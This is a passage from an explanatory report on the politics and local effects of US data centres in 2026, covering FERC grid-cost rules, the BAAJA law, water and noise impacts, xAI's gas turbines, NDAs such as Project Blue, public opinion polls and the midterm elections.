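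A data centre that brings its own generation avoids that interruption, but only new generation helps. If it signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, other customers must replace the power it takes. A new plant can also arrive years after the data centre, and if the developer cancels the project, someone else may have to pay for the plant. The Energy Department raised this last problem in a rare October filing at FERC. According to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the department said that tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear could help assign generation costs to the customers responsible.

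In November five grid operators each filed a different proposal (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review. A joint review makes sense because a power plant near a data centre can reduce the need for new lines, which separate studies might miss. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

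### What BAAJA makes data centres pay

By then Congress was close to giving FERC much more to do. In September 2026 Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, had introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, while the Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds voted against it (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour and most House Democrats opposed (Blum 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*). Trump signed it two days later.

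The law covers AI data centres, sites that provide software services and cryptocurrency mines, if they meet its criteria. They must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Before a utility builds or upgrades anything for one of these sites, the utility must obtain a financial guarantee or other funding from the site's operator. The operator may still be liable after it ends the contract or stops buying power. In the earlier example, the developer could therefore have to pay some of the $396 million that an Ohio-style minimum payment leaves to other customers.

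FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose the rule that divides these costs. It then has a year to finish the rule (Camacho and Tamborrino, 2026, *Congress notched the permitting reform win*), so the final version may not exist until March 2028. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, plans to take part in the rulemaking and wants to "refine and improve upon" the data centre provisions. FERC must also write at least seven other rules under the law, and it lost more than a tenth of its staff in 2025.

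Supporters have made broad claims about the payment rules. Wright said anyone developing a data centre must now also develop power for it and ensure that local electricity prices do not rise. Whitehouse said the bill would "end data center free-loading", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

Kircher and Cha (2026) argue in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that the protection is much narrower. In their reading, the bill gave FERC clear duties and deadlines only for transmission, which makes up about 15% of a retail electricity bill. For the other 85%, it mostly set out voluntary steps for states. They add that the legislation did nothing for people who heat their homes with gas, whose bills could rise if data centres push up gas prices or utilities spread the cost of new pipelines.

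Kircher and Cha wrote a week before the Senate passed an amended version of the bill, and EconoTimes reports that the signed law also forbids charging other customers for extra retail costs tied to data centres. But even a strict ban would not stop data centres from raising capacity prices, so Wright's description seems too strong unless FERC and the states address much more than transmission.

### How much is $55 billion?

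Heinrich's office said that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years. The figure comes from Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, a white paper by the consultancy Grid Strategies, with support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. They estimate that $35 billion of this is additional, so data centres would have paid about $20 billion anyway.

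The additional money comes to $3.5 billion a year. US customers other than data centres used about 3,900 TWh in 2024. If the whole sum reduced their bills equally, an average home would save:

$3.5 billion ÷ 3,900 billion kWh × 10,500 kWh ≈ $9 a year

Homes near many data centres could save more, and homes elsewhere less. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion in capacity costs to data centres for a single year in one region. The transmission payments are worth having but small by comparison, and they depend on a rule that FERC has not yet written.

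The law could lower bills in other ways, mainly by making it easier to build power plants and lines. Kircher and Cha cite estimates from Resources for the Future and Rhodium Group that the law as a whole would save households $3 to $6 a month, though not for several years. That is small compared with the rise in capacity charges that many PJM customers have already seen.

### What it changes about permits

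Most of the nearly 500-page act concerns permits. It sets faster timelines for solar farms, power lines, oil and gas pipelines and other projects, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. It also makes it harder for the federal government to withdraw a permit after final approval, which protects both wind farms and pipelines from a president who opposes them.

FERC must require utilities to plan transmission lines between regions as well as within them. It also gains the power to issue permits for interstate lines that it considers "necessary in the national interest" and to decide how to divide their cost. States usually choose the routes, and FERC's earlier emergency authority required the Energy Department's approval first and provided no way to recover costs. Camacho and Tamborrino reported that Matthew Christiansen, a former FERC general counsel, calls the new power a "Sword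 of Damocles" because utilities may build bigger lines themselves to prevent a competitor from getting a federal permit.

None of this lets FERC approve a data centre over a township's objection, and the bill also creates a programme to give local governments technical advice about data centres. But more power lines and pipelines would help developers, whose biggest obstacle is getting power. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both the claim that the bill is an unqualified gift to the industry and some supporters' claim that it doesn't help data centres at all.

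### Environmental groups and Virginia

The act divided people who want to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The American Clean Power Association and Advanced Energy United, which represent clean-energy companies, supported it. So did the climate group Evergreen Action, which made its case in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill, Not a Pro Data Center Bill*. Wind and solar farms are often far from cities, so they need long transmission lines, which are especially hard to permit.

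Earthjustice, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation opposed the law, partly because it also helps pipelines and Trump will control the federal agencies that use it for two more years. Opponents also objected to weaker environmental reviews and less protection for tribes. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democratic senator from Nevada who supports faster permitting in general, voted no because she thought changes to historic preservation law threatened tribal sovereignty.

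Part of this disagreement is about what developers will build first. If the main result is more transmission lines, cleaner power can reach more customers. If lines still take many years to build and gas plants beside data centres take two or three, emissions could rise. Kircher and Cha warn that the payment rules could encourage these gas plants, because a data centre that leaves the grid and burns its own gas can avoid transmission charges. They write that nothing in the bill prevented this.

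Opponents also chose to make data centres central to their campaign. Within hours of the bill's release they discussed linking it to data centres, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap describes. This was shrewd, since far more people were angry about data centres than about environmental review. Supporters responded by presenting the bill as a way to make data centres pay.

*Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the signing raised concern in Loudoun County, Virginia, and from Senator Tim Kaine about further growth and higher utility costs. Virginia's other Democratic senator, Mark Warner, had voted to advance the bill in November, according to the opponents' campaign No Dirty Data Center Deal. Virginians could gain more than most from rules that charge data centres for transmission. But the act is also meant to relieve the shortage of power,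 which is one of the few things slowing construction in the state.

### An exemption already under way

On the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would weaken the act's payment rules. The bill would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications-related services from those rules, according to Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, won unanimous consent for it. *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter to House leaders, complains that the Senate passed the bill without a debate or a recorded vote.

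Exempting a local internet provider would probably have little effect on anyone's bill, but the wording may cover much more. Earthjustice thinks the exemption could include cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, and sites that run models such as Claude and ChatGPT for users, though it says the effect is uncertain. If regulators or courts accepted that reading, many of the largest data centres could escape the new transmission rates, and the $55 billion estimate would be far too high. The bill also has provisions that opponents of new power lines might welcome, including standards for how developers treat landowners and authority for FERC to order repairs to damaged land. It needs a two-thirds majority in the House, which will probably vote on 8 December.

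## What harms do neighbours fear, and what has been measured?

Making data centres pay for the grid doesn't address neighbours' worries about their wells, the air or noise at night. Apart from complaints about bills, the best-supported objections are to secrecy and to the gas turbines that some companies run beside their data centres. Whether water or noise is a problem depends heavily on the site. Fears that data centres will drain the country's water or use up its farmland are overstated, but data centres can still take a lot of water from a dry river basin or a lot of land from a farming township.

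### How a data centre uses water

Heat usually leaves a large data centre through three loops, according to *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026). The first carries heat away from the chips in air or liquid. The second, which often uses chilled water, carries it to the building's cooling plant, and the third releases it outdoors. Any liquid in the first two loops is recirculated for a long time, so they need little more once filled. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW site takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, the amount three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

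Most of the water use depends on the third loop. In a cooling tower, pumps spray warm water through moving air, and some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, much like a car radiator, and evaporates no water. Some systems do both, running dry for most of the year and spraying water on hot days.

Residents can learn little from the term "closed-loop" in a press release, because it may describe only the pipes around the chips. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre under construction in Indiana whose owner advertises a closed-loop system that recirculates the same water. The owner has still reserved 8 million gallons of water a day, because the site will evaporate water in the hottest weather.

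Dry cooling uses less water than evaporative cooling but more electricity. Technology companies report that evaporative cooling cuts a site's electricity use by 25–35%, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year is smaller. Of two Nevada data centres with the same owner, the mostly dry-cooled one needed 6–10% more electricity for the same computing.

Generating that extra electricity also uses water, since many power plants have cooling towers. A gas plant with a cooling tower consumes 490–1,900 litres per megawatt-hour and a coal plant 1,970–3,940, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). The table compares evaporative and dry cooling for a site whose computers use 100 MW for an hour. It uses one large operator's average for evaporative cooling and assumes that dry cooling needs an extra 10 MWh.

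| Cooling | Water on site | Extra water at a gas plant | Extra water at a coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 113,000 litres | None | None |
| Dry | About zero | 4,900–19,000 litres | 19,700–39,400 litres |

Dry cooling therefore saves water overall in this example, even with coal power. Its main drawback is that it uses the most extra electricity on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Newer AI hardware may reduce this problem. Masanet notes that if the liquid entering the server racks can be as warm as 45°C, a dry cooler could work without chillers in outside air of up to 40°C.

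### Small national totals, scarce local capacity

*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) estimates that 472 large US data centres consume about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly the household use of 2–3 million people. A quarter of that evaporates at the data centres, and the rest at power plants and from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Researchers disagree about whether to count the reservoirs, which also store water for farms and cities. Without them, the total falls to about 200 billion litres.

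These totals are all imprecise. Many operators do not publish water use for individual sites, and Masanet found that differences in study design could change a US estimate by a factor of about 24.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), replies that data centres directly account for only 0.5% of US industrial water use, according to InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report. That national share is small, but a town cannot draw on the national supply, and the figure leaves out the water used by the power plants that supply data centres.

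A town can run short of water capacity on the hottest days. Data centres' peak daily water use is often six times their average and sometimes more than ten times, according to Han and colleagues. Data centres also evaporate about 75% of the water they take, compared with 12% for other customers of public water systems, so much less returns through the sewers. Han and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site with evaporative cooling needs 0.5–2.5 million gallons a day at its peak. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average water system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day of spare capacity.

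In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons of water a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". The Indiana site may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when new supplies should arrive. Developers can pay for water projects, and one has committed up to $400 million to water systems in Louisiana, but even with funding, finding and developing a new source can take 20 years.

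The risk from direct cooling is greatest in the West and the south-central states, where Guidi and Dominici found the most overlap between data centres and scarce water. They assumed that every site cools equally efficiently, so their map can suggest where to look but does not measure any one data centre. Data centres can also account for a large share of water use in wetter places. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) estimates that they account for 9–12% of the water that users consume and do not return in the Potomac basin, which includes northern Virginia. A council assessing the risk should ask for the developer's peak daily demand, because an annual average can hide days of high use.

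### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The most serious air pollution dispute involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in south Memphis, near the mostly Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The company needed power sooner than the grid could supply it, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, when the site had no air permit for any of them. The company's supporters argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

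Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The measurements near xAI's site in Memphis do not show how much of this pollution residents breathed in. Tests for the city found no dangerous levels, but they covered only two days in June 2025, too few to represent a year, and did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. TIME reported that University of Tennessee researchers had found peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site 79% higher than before xAI arrived. A higher peak does not show how much average exposure rose, and other industry and heavy traffic in Memphis also pollute the air. Continuous monitoring in the neighbourhood before and after the turbines started would have given a much better answer.

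xAI put turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI had installed and run dozens of them unlawfully, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Federal law generally treats a site as a major source of pollution if it can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 10 tons of a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde. If the allegations are even roughly right, the turbines' emissions are well above both thresholds.

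The act lets private citizens sue polluters, which Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls an "essential backstop" when regulators fail to act. The Trump administration asked to join the NAACP's case against xAI as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The judge refused in October 2026. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the suit. xAI also cited national security, telling an appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

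On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the NAACP's turbine lawsuit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The case can go ahead, but the court has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

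Most data centres instead buy power from the grid. Garman says their diesel generators hardly run except for compulsory tests, and JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, also found in 2024 that operators used them very little. Fear of constant diesel fumes is therefore overstated for an ordinary site, though the generators could run more if grid operators ask data centres to switch to them during shortages. This conclusion does not apply to a campus with its own gas plant.

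### Noise

A data centre's fans and chillers run all night, and people living nearby often describe a low hum. There are far fewer public measurements for noise than for water, and the usual way of measuring noise can miss this hum.

Most noise ordinances set limits in A-weighted decibels, or dBA. The A-weighting imitates human hearing at fairly low volumes by giving less weight to deep sounds. It subtracts about 26 decibels from a hum at 63 hertz, close to the lowest notes of a bass guitar:

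75 dB − 26 dB = 49 dBA

If the ordinance allows 55 dBA at night, this hum is well below the legal limit. Yet a person can hear it clearly, and low frequencies pass through walls and windows more easily than high ones. Some limits are very loose. Texas law presumes that a noise is unreasonable only if it exceeds 85 decibels after an official has warned whoever is making it.

Sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 60 decibels at 200 metres becomes about 48 at 800 metres. Sound from a long row of machines fades more slowly. JLARC found that a third of Virginia's data centres were near residential areas. It recommended letting local governments require noise studies before approval and set separate limits for low-frequency noise.

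Developers usually compare data centres with other industry. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page describes "minimal impacts to local traffic, noise, and air quality relative to other industrial projects". That may well be true of a site in an industrial park, but it is little comfort to someone living next to what used to be a soybean field. Noise complaints are credible near the fence and at sites with turbines, but much less so a mile or two away.

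### Farmland, house prices and power lines

The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland. A thousand campuses of 1,000 acres each would take about 0.1% of it, so data centres do not threaten the country's food supply. The loss can be noticeable in a single township, however. Saline's 575-acre site is about 2.5% of a standard Midwestern township of 36 square miles, and the land is unlikely to become a farm again. But a rule that stops a farming family from selling can cost them their retirement savings.

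Many homeowners expect their property to lose value, but in the Brookings study of job growth, home prices rose by 2–5% on average. The general fear therefore looks overstated, though it may be justified for people living across the road from a data centre, because homes beside the generators can lose value even when the average for the whole area rises. Higher prices are also bad for renters.

Power lines can affect people who live nowhere near a data centre. A 60-mile high-voltage line with a cleared strip 200 feet wide covers about 1,450 acres, more than twice the area of Saline's site. Farmers can often keep planting beneath the wires, but a utility can usually force an owner to sell it the right to cross the land. Data centre developers normally can't do this. The counties along the route may also get little tax revenue in return.

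### Climate

A data centre's effect on the climate depends on which power plants supply the extra electricity it needs. The table estimates emissions for the 1 GW campus described at the beginning, which uses about 7 TWh a year, based on rounded emission rates for each kind of plant. The estimates exclude methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

| Where the added power comes from | Tonnes of CO₂ per MWh | Tonnes of CO₂ per year |
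|---|---|---|
| New wind, solar or nuclear plants | Near zero | Near zero |
| An efficient new gas plant | 0.4 | 2.8 million |
| Less efficient turbines on site | 0.6 | 4.2 million |
| An old coal plant that stays open | 1.0 | 7 million |

A typical American car emits about 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so even the efficient gas plant emits as much as about 600,000 cars. A data centre that Amazon is planning in Texas has a permit to emit up to 33 million tonnes a year, InternetUA reports. That is nearly 12 times as much as the efficient gas plant, and around 0.7% of US emissions from energy. Actual emissions are likely to be lower than the permit allows.

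Technology companies reply that they are among the world's largest buyers of renewable energy. Those purchases matter if they lead to wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. But a contract does not change which plants are running nearby on a still winter night, which is why Guidi and Dominici based their estimates on the actual regional grid. The climate objection is well supported where the new supply is mainly gas, as it often is when developers want power within two or three years, and federal orders that keep old coal plants open strengthen it. The objection is weak where a company has paid for enough new clean power to match its use.

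### Secrecy and Project Blue

Residents can argue about water or noise only if they know someone has proposed a data centre. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies.

Developers have a fair reason for some secrecy. If landowners learn that Amazon is buying, they will raise their prices, and competitors may bid for the same site. But that reason no longer applies once the developer has secured the land.

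In March 2023 the procurement director of Pima County, Arizona, which includes Tucson, signed a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a data centre code-named Project Blue. The county promised to hide the company's role for five years or until the project was finished, according to AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news site that obtained the agreement. If anyone requested the records, the county would give AWS ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to block their release.

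The agreement kept elected officials in the dark as well. County supervisor Matt Heinz told AZ Luminaria (2025) that he was bound by an NDA he had not known about. Mayor Regina Romero met the project's leaders in 2023 without learning that it was a data centre. Nikki Lee, the council member for the area, saw a draft agreement in May 2025 but could not discuss it publicly until July. By then the supervisors had voted 3–2 to sell the land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. They could not examine how the likely operator had behaved in other towns, because they did not officially know who it was. (AWS said that it had only considered Arizona and had made no commitment to the project.)

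The plan changed quickly after it became public. In August 2025 the Tucson council refused to annex the site, a step that would have given it city water. In September Beale announced a new air-cooled design that would use little water. State regulators approved the power agreement 4–1 that December, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Heinz later said that Amazon was no longer involved (KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*).

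Project Blue's first phase could be complete by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). Its wells have permits for 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year (about 31 million gallons), which is roughly the indoor use of 620 homes and modest for such a large site. Opponents probably saved a desert city a good deal of water, though they did not stop the data centre. The developer could have offered the design that uses less water two years earlier if residents had been able to ask for it.

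Pima County now requires officials to name the company before any public vote. It updated its rules in September 2026, and the changes also affect existing agreements, according to *Pima County to revise data center rules* (Cree, 2026). Microsoft gave up non-disclosure agreements with local governments in March 2026, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Amazon did the same on 2 October, two days after Representative Jamie Raskin opened an inquiry into the practice. Later that month, *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) reported that Google and Meta had also promised to be more open.

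These promises have gaps. Amazon had not said whether it would release officials from NDAs they had already signed, or whether the new policy covered contractors negotiating on its behalf, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). An independent developer such as Beale can also ask for an NDA. Even when a contract is public, important parts can be redacted. In Georgia, an agreement between Google and a local water authority contained page after page of redactions, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

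Secrecy is the best documented of these grievances, because the signed agreements exist, and it makes the others harder to resolve. A resident who learns of a data centre after two years of private talks has little reason to believe the developer's figures on water, even when they are correct.

### Stratos in Box Elder County

Several of these objections arose together in Box Elder County, a rural and heavily Republican part of northern Utah. The investor Kevin O'Leary, known from the television programme *Shark Tank*, proposed a data centre development there called Stratos, on about 40,000 acres, nearly three times the size of Manhattan.

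Opponents led a tour of the site in July 2026 and warned of harm to the Great Salt Lake, wildlife habitat and nearby communities, according to *Community unites over concerns about proposed Box Elder data center* (Martin, 2026). The lake has no outlet and has shrunk for decades, and wind blows dust from its exposed bed towards the cities. Even a modest loss of water can matter, and water that evaporates in a cooling tower upstream never reaches the lake. How much Stratos would add to the problem depends on its cooling and its power plants, so residents had good reason to want those details early. The developers filed their long-promised water application only after months of argument. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* described the application as the most detailed look yet at the plan.

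In June O'Leary agreed to give up 20,000 acres, half the site. The concession followed demands from Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, who had faced a strong public backlash along with other state leaders, according to Harris (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center*. Halving the area protects habitat and grazing land, but it does not necessarily halve water use or emissions, which depend on how many computers the site holds. The remaining 20,000 acres could still hold dozens of campuses the size of Saline's.

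The dispute continued after the smaller plan. Stratos faced three lawsuits while its developers kept moving ahead, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that county leaders have since banned large data centres and adopted guidelines for smaller ones.

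## Who opposes data centres, and how has that shaped US elections?

The people of Box Elder County are typical in not wanting a data centre nearby. In March 2026 a Gallup poll found that 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By autumn both parties were running advertisements against data centres. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day, though data centres probably explain only a small part of that.

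### What the polls asked

From 2 to 18 March, Gallup asked adults whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Only 7% were strongly in favour, and another 20% somewhat.

Majorities in both parties opposed AI data centres in their area, but strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56%) than among independents (48%) or Republicans (39%), according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Total opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%) than in the East (68%) and the West (63%). It hardly varied with age, race, education or income, or between cities and the countryside. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and Gallup has never found more than 63% against one since it began asking in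 2001.

Gallup had not asked about data centres before, so its poll cannot show a change since 2025. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which 44% supported building data centres and 42% opposed it. Opinion has clearly turned against data centres since then, but comparing polls that asked different questions is not a reliable way to measure how much.

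The best evidence that opposition has grown comes from the University of Pennsylvania, which asked the same survey question twice in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months. A University of Massachusetts survey in August found a similar level of opposition, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

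| Poll | Date and sample | Opposed to a local data centre | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026, US adults | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| University of Massachusetts | August 2026, 1,000 adults | 65% | About 11% |

Annenberg found 49% opposed and Gallup found 71% at about the same time, probably because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, while Gallup asked them to pick a side. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. So a large group had no firm view in the spring, and some of them had apparently become opposed by the summer.

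The two later surveys also found majorities against in both parties. In the Massachusetts survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were opposed.

### Would people accept data centres somewhere else?

A fair number of people seem content for data centres to be built, but not near them. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey that Brookings cites, only 14% were willing to live close to one, and 64% did not think building data centres "at a rapid rate" was a good thing. The other 36% approved of fast construction or were unsure.

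But the 64% suggests that the objection goes beyond people's own neighbourhoods. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The polls are strong evidence that Americans don't want a data centre nearby and fairly good evidence that they want construction to slow down. They are much weaker evidence of how many data centres people think the country should have, because someone can favour a temporary ban without opposing all data centres.

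The reasons people give also depend on how a pollster asks. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words in April, half mentioned the resources data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Only about a fifth mentioned economic harm, which included higher utility bills. Yet when Reuters/Ipsos asked about bills directly, 77% said they worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates. Most people seem to share this concern once somebody raises it, which makes it useful in a campaign. Among the minority who wanted a local data centre, 55% cited jobs.

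### An unusual coalition

Data centres need a lot of land, so developers have moved into rural areas where environmental campaigners used to have few allies. Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex in New Mexico near the Mexican border. The environmental group Center for Biological Diversity challenged the state's approval of wells to supply it. Farmers and ranchers there fear for their water rights. One of their advocates, Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, ran for the county commission as a Republican, according to ABC News' *all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (2026).

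Black-led groups in Memphis were fighting xAI's turbines well before most politicians took an interest. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the national opposition back to these groups and says they want a real say in what gets built as well as protection from pollution. Utility bills lead people with no data centre nearby to join the opposition. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that bills and data centres came up at almost every door. The state consumer advocates who challenged PJM's auction are also concerned about bills, but their case is about who pays rather than whether to build.

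Left-wing populists and some conservatives use similar language. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents the November results as a revolt against "tech oligarchs". Daniel Horowitz, a columnist for the conservative outlet The Blaze, also attacks "Big Tech oligarchs", but his complaint is that they helped Democrats censor Americans during the pandemic. He wants Republicans to take up the cause as defenders of property rights and community values.

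The coalition also includes people who fear AI itself. Brookings suggests that data centres have become a proxy for these fears, because residents can fight a building that needs a local permit but can't vote on what a technology company invents. This is probably partly right. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

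The rapid growth in opposition in 2026 more likely came from the spread of data centre projects, and news about them, than from fear of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country hardly moved (42% in the spring and 39% in the summer). Frequent users of AI were more hopeful about the technology, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, close to the 64% among people who never used it.

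The members of this coalition agree that developers have had too much power and residents too little, but they disagree about what should happen next. Climate Power, a campaign group, wants data centres to run on new clean energy, while voters in two Kansas communities banned both large data centres and certain battery storage systems in the same measures. Batteries are one of the main ways to supply solar and wind power at night or in calm weather. A farmer who wants to sell land to a developer also disagrees with the neighbour who wants the council to prevent it.

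Democrats in Congress are split as well. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has joined Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez in supporting a moratorium, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Others would let construction continue if data centres paid more of its costs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, opposes a national ban because parts of the country want the investment.

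### The first warnings, in 2025

Data centres first became prominent in state elections in November 2025. In Virginia, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to make data centres pay their own way. John McAuliff, another Democrat, took a state legislative seat from a Republican after campaigning largely on data centre growth. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship on a promise to freeze electricity rates. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) partly attributes Democratic wins in both states and in Georgia to data centres.

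Virginia and New Jersey are weak evidence, since both lean Democratic and the president's party usually does badly there in the year after a presidential election. Georgia is more informative. Its Public Service Commission regulates electricity rates, and Republicans had held all or most of the five seats for decades. Democrats won two of them with about 60% of the vote after criticising special deals for technology companies. But Georgia's electricity prices also reflected the cost of new nuclear reactors at the Vogtle plant, so people who voted against high bills were not necessarily voting against data centres.

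The opposition was also growing in places that Democrats rarely win. By December 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting revolts in Indiana and Ohio as well as Virginia and Pennsylvania.

### Both parties change sides

Politicians were slow to follow. In June 2026, few supported a pause or a ban, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then, Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, had paused new tax breaks after an independent report put the state's lost revenue at more than $1 billion in one year. A Washington Post analysis of 4,300 posts and newsletters found that Democrats began criticising data centres in 2025 and that Republicans turned sharply against them in the six months before the analysis appeared, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*.

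The issue had already hurt local officials at the polls. In Independence, Missouri, residents petitioned for a vote on tax incentives for an AI data centre, but a judge ruled in March that the city's ordinance was not subject to a referendum. Voters later recalled a council member who had supported the incentives, with nearly 70% in favour of removal. Two other council members who supported the incentives had lost their races earlier in the year.

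In the 2026 campaign, candidates attacked each other for having helped the industry:

- **Ohio:** The Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". As lieutenant governor, Husted had supported tax breaks for them and encouraged towns to host them. Brown won.
- **Texas:** The Democrat Gina Hinojosa accused Governor Greg Abbott of being too sympathetic to data centres and called for a moratorium until the legislature could act. Abbott responded by backing an "audit" of their development, but lost. James Talarico, who wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption, won the Senate race.
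- **Michigan:** Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate, came out for a one-year moratorium in August. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who supported a local moratorium and federal regulation.
- **Georgia:** Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who had called for a statewide pause in construction, won the governorship. Democrats also gained a third seat on the utility commission.
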